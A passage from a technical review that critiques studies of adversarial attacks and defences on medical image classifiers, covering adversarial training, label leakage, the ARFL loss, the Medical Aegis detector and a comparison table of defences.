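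Ghamizi and colleagues measure how harmful a wrong answer is by multiplying the model's output for each disease by how rarely that disease occurs with the original one. Infiltration and atelectasis often occur together, so confusing them adds much less to the score than confusing infiltration with a collapsed lung. Rarity is only a rough substitute for harm, though. Mistaking a tumour for the pneumonia that often accompanies it could be far worse than confusing two minor findings that seldom occur together.

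The paper's results fail a standard check, which is that a white-box attack should do at least as well as one transferred from another model. The model trained on several datasets combined gave the correct top answer 4.78% of the time under the white-box attack, but only 2.25% to 2.53% of the time under attacks transferred from five other models. For most of the models, it made little difference which model the attacker had used. The paper's tables don't give the same scores for clean images, so some of the wrong answers may have been wrong before any attack.

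### Adversarial training on cancer images

One study tested adversarial training on 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI scans of 831 patients. The researchers used VGG16, an older 16-layer network, to decide whether each image showed cancer. Its accuracy on clean images was 75.4% for CT, 76.4% for mammograms and 93.6% for MRI. They then trained it on batches that were half clean images and half PGD examples.

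Across the ε values tested, this raised accuracy under attack by up to 42.9 percentage points on CT, 35.7 on mammograms and 73.2 on MRI, but the benefit shrank as attacks grew stronger. Training with too large an ε stopped the model from learning properly, even on clean images. The three test attacks were FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same as PGD. All three follow the gradient of the loss, so a model whose gradient is hidden could resist all of them.

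The researchers also used attacks to identify images that were more likely to be misdiagnosed even without an attack. When they removed the 20% of test images whose diagnosis was easiest to change, accuracy on the remaining clean images rose by 3.7 to 5.9 points. A hospital could send these cases to a radiologist if it had time to run PGD on every scan.

Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, use the same half-and-half mixture and add a new term to the loss. Their method, ARFL, is meant to favour features that correlate with the correct diagnosis. The term is

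L_robust = −(1/HW) · Σᵢⱼ σ(|fᵢⱼ · y|),

where fᵢⱼ is the value at one position of the network's last feature map, H and W are the map's height and width, σ squeezes large values towards 1, and y is +1 for one diagnosis and −1 for the other.

As written, this formula cannot do what they intend. Since y is always +1 or −1, |fᵢⱼ · y| equals |fᵢⱼ|, and the diagnosis drops out. A feature value of 3 gets the same reward on a cancerous mammogram as on a healthy one, so the term encourages large feature values regardless of diagnosis. Large values might help for some other reason, but they could also inflate the class scores and leave PGD with almost no gradient, so an attack on the class scores would be an especially useful check.

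In *Safe Breast Cancer Diagnosis Resilient to Mammographic Adversarial Samples* (2025), Hao and colleagues tested ARFL on 4,346 mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) and 5,202 from the public Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD). The table gives AUROC, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Training | UPMC, clean | UPMC, attacked | CMMD, clean | CMMD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
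| Ordinary | 0.692 | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.415 |
| Attacked images only | 0.617 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.437 |
| Half clean, half attacked | 0.657 | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.663 |
| Half and half, with ARFL | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.673 |
| TRADES | 0.637 | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.619 |

Training on the half-and-half mixture of clean and attacked images accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the Chinese mammograms. ARFL added 0.01 under attack, while the standard deviation between splits was about 0.03. On the Pittsburgh images, ARFL added 0.082, but the half-and-half model without it had a standard deviation of 0.094. The statistically significant difference that Hao and colleagues report is between two versions that both use ARFL, one trained on the mixture and one on attacked images only, so it supports using the mixture but does not show that ARFL helps.

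The attack was extremely weak. Hao and colleagues trained with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.01 but tested with ε = 0.0001, which is a hundred times smaller. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the test limit is one-fortieth of a grey level in an 8-bit file and less than half a level in a 12-bit file, so saving the image in either format would erase the attack. They chose the test limit because larger perturbations would be obvious to the eye, but even their training limit is only about two and a half grey levels in an 8-bit file. The results show how fragile the ordinary models are, but not whether ARFL would resist an attack that could be stored in an ordinary image file.

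### Attacks that give away the label

The same Pittsburgh group tried to defend against mammograms altered by a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to detect its fakes. The GAN inserts features that look like cancer or healthy tissue. The attacker doesn't need the classifier's weights. The alterations go well beyond small perturbations and can fool radiologists too.

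*New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks*, Carey's report from a 2023 radiology conference, gives an AUROC of 0.999 for ordinary adversarial training. The researchers recognised this near-perfect score as a result of label leakage, meaning that the attacked images contained a clue to their correct label. For instance, if a generator always makes cancerous mammograms look healthy and healthy ones look cancerous, a model can learn to spot the generator's traces and reverse the apparent diagnosis.

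The group's defence, label-independent data augmentation (LIDA), is meant to make the model rely on real signs of disease. According to Carey, LIDA improved results on attacked images without worsening them on clean ones. The data came from one institution. Testing with a second generator would show whether the model had only learned patterns specific to the first.

Label leakage may also explain some strange results on skin cancer. Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared five network designs on 3,297 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. They trained each network with 10-step PGD at ε = 2/255 and tested it at ε = 4/255. The last attack in the table combines the cross-entropy version of PGD with Square Attack, both of which are parts of AutoAttack.

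| Network after adversarial training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | Two AutoAttack parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 82.7 | 66.2 | 27.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.2 | 85.6 | 64.7 | 47.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 19.9 | 0.2 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.5 | 80.8 | 46.1 | 7.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 82.3 | 81.2 | 78.6 | 73.8 |

Three of the five networks classified images better after an FGSM attack than before. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a network trained on attacked images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Batch normalisation is another possible cause. It rescales the signals inside a network using averages collected during training. If the training images were all attacked, those averages may not suit clean images. The first four networks normally use batch normalisation and ConvNeXt does not, which would fit the pattern.

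Whatever the cause, training evidently went wrong for some of these networks. A program that always answered "benign" would be right about 55% of the time, more often than EfficientNet-B2 on clean images. Neethunath and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt's design makes it easier to defend, and they suspect that depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel of the image separately, make the two mobile networks fragile. But ConvNeXt uses depthwise convolutions too. The comparison also uses only one training run per network, with the same settings for all five, and those settings may have suited ConvNeXt best.

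ConvNeXt's result is more convincing than the ranking. It kept 73.8% accuracy on 224×224-pixel images against attacks at twice the limit used in its training, and its accuracy fell steadily as the attacks got stronger. The stronger attacks were necessary to reveal weaknesses in the other networks. ResNet-50, for example, was only 12 points behind ConvNeXt under 20-step PGD but 46 points behind under the combined attack.

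### Tests with missing or misleading details

In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) report an even larger recovery on photographs of five skin conditions. PGD reduced a vision transformer's accuracy from 94.4% to 27.6%, and adversarial training raised its accuracy on attacked images to 90.0%. The same training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 70.0% to 81.6% and VGG16's from 54.4% to 82.6%.

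The paper gives neither ε nor the number of PGD steps, so readers can't tell how hard the test was. It is also unclear whether the team computed new perturbations against the retrained models. If the team reused perturbations computed on the old weights, the 90.0% shows only that the transformer had learned to resist those.

Sadik and colleagues conclude that transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks because transformers compare all parts of an image at once. However, one aim of the study was to compute perturbations on the transformer and transfer them to the other two networks. If those networks' accuracies of 70.0% and 54.4% come from the transferred attacks, they faced an easier test than the transformer, which faced a white-box attack. Otherwise, 70% accuracy under PGD would be surprising for an undefended ResNet-50, since Ma and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept only 0.4%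 accuracy on skin images when each pixel could change by at most one grey level.

Hasan and colleagues show more clearly how a weak test can mislead. They expected compressing their malaria classifier's weights to 8-bit whole numbers to also protect it, because rounding might disrupt the gradient. Under FGSM, the compressed model kept 68% accuracy and the uncompressed one only 15%, which seemed to confirm this. But under PGD, as described earlier, the compressed model got every answer wrong.

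They attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which rounding hides the gradient from a single-step attack. That doesn't quite fit their procedure, because they compute the gradients on the uncompressed model, which has no 8-bit weights to hide them. The single-step perturbations may instead have transferred poorly from the uncompressed model to the compressed one. Either way, a developer who tested only with FGSM would have reported a successful defence.

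The malaria study's data split is also hard to judge. The team randomly divided its images of single cells into training, validation and test sets. One blood smear contains many cells, so cells from the same patient could easily have ended up in both the training and test sets. That could have inflated the clean accuracy of 98%, but it cannot explain the fall to zero.

### An adaptive test of a medical detector

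Yao, He and Zhou (2021), in *Medical Aegis*, went further than most medical researchers in attacking their own defence. Medical Aegis detects attacked images so that the software can reject them. It first compresses each image as a JPEG, which removes fine detail, and then classifies it. Each diagnosis has its own additional network, called a Shield, which checks whether the classifier's internal features look normal for that diagnosis. Each Shield's training includes PGD examples designed to fool that Shield.

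The Shield uses both early and late layers of the classifier because attackers have much less control over the early ones. Yao and colleagues measured this with an attack that raised the average feature value in each layer as far as possible, with pixel changes limited to 4/256. On retinal photographs, the average rose by 7% in the first layer and by 481% in the layer just before the output. JPEG compression at quality 70 reduced the 481% rise to 54%.

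In the adaptive test of Medical Aegis, the attacker knew the classifier, the compression step and the Shield. The attacks ran for 100 steps at a limit of 16/256 and used the backward-pass approximation to get past the JPEG step. Some made the internal features resemble those of clean images, while others followed the Shield's own gradient. Across two classifiers, Medical Aegis separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.987 on retinal photographs and 0.997 on chest X-rays. Detection relied mostly on the early layers. Against the attack that follows the Shield's gradient, a Shield that used only the earliest of its four layers scored 0.999, while one that used only one of the two latest layers scored 0.42 or less, apparently even with compression in place.

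The Carlini-Wagner attack, which took no account of the Shield, lowered AUROC on retinal photographs to 0.923, further than any of the adaptive attacks did. This suggests that the adaptive attacks missed a weakness, since an informed attacker could use Carlini-Wagner too. However, Carlini-Wagner perturbations are as small as possible, so the compression may have removed them, leaving images that looked normal and were diagnosed correctly. AUROC can't distinguish these two cases, because it counts every undetected attack as a failure. The share of images that are both misdiagnosed and undetected would show which explanation is right.

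In one of the paper's measures, the detector is set to reject 10% of clean images. If one scan in 10,000 had an adversarial perturbation, that setting would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack.

### The defences side by side

The table lists these trials alongside the medical defences described in earlier sections. For a defence that consists of changes to the model's weights, "yes" in the adaptive column means that the trained model was tested with a white-box attack.

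| Images | Defence | Attack | Steps | Adaptive? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five MedMNIST tasks, 32×32 | TRADES | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Standard set | Yes | 57% to 74% accuracy, against at most 0.04% undefended |
| Skin lesions | PGD training of ConvNeXt | Two AutoAttack parts, 4/255 | Many | Yes | 73.8% accuracy |
| Retinal photographs, X-rays | Medical Aegis | Three kinds of adaptive attack, 16/256 | 100 | Yes | Detection AUROC of 0.987 or more |
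| Tissue slides | Blur filter | Universal pattern, recomputed through the filter | Many | Yes | Accuracy fell sharply again |
| X-rays, mammograms, ultrasound | RTDA | PGD, several limits | 20 | Yes | Ahead of plain adversarial training only on mammograms |
| CT, mammograms, MRI | Half-and-half PGD training | FGSM, basic iterative method, PGD | One or many | Yes | Gains of up to 36 to 73 points |
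| Mammograms | ARFL | PGD, 0.0001 | 7 | Yes | AUROC of 0.67 to 0.68 |
| Malaria cells | 8-bit compression | PGD, 0.03 | 20 | No | 0% accuracy |
| Skin conditions | Adversarial training of a transformer | PGD, ε not stated | Not stated | Unclear | 90.0% accuracy |
| Mammograms | LIDA | GAN-altered images | – | No | Better than ordinary training |
| X-rays, skin lesions | MedRDF (random noise, filter and vote) | PGD, 8/255 | 100 | No | 89.6% and 64.1% accuracy |
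| Six kinds, including X-rays | Robust-MAIL (random filters and noise) | PGD, 4/255, one random draw | Many | Partly | 44% to 91% accuracy |
| Thyroid ultrasound | Random resizing and blur | Speckle and frequency attacks | 500 queries | No | Dice up from 0.47 to 0.55 under speckle, no significant gain under frequency |

Adversarial training has the strongest support. Mouton and colleagues' TRADES models and the ConvNeXt model both kept most of their accuracy under attacks that reduced the accuracy of ordinary models to almost zero, although the TRADES models were tested on very small images and the ConvNeXt result comes from a single training run. Medical Aegis also resisted attackers who knew how it worked, but its JPEG step is fixed, so this result doesn't show whether random transformations are effective.

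The blur filter and 8-bit compression both failed once the test improved. Researchers have tested ARFL and RTDA with white-box attacks, but the attacks on ARFL were far too small, and those on RTDA may not have converged on mammograms.

None of the studies in the table tested a random defence with EOT, and Gabriel and Yusuf did not use it to test their vote over flipped and shifted X-rays. The evidence that EOT defeats such defences comes from photographs, and none of these studies checked whether it also holds for medical images.

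Computing time is not a good reason to leave the test out. MedRDF classifies 10,000 noisy copies of every X-ray, which takes 3.8 seconds. An EOT attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step needs 2,000 forward and backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, the attack would take as long as 6,000 classifications, or about 2.3 seconds, which is less than the diagnosis takes. Dietrich and McShannon could run their 500-query search again with the thyroid defences switched on. At five copies per query, that would take 2,500 passes per image.
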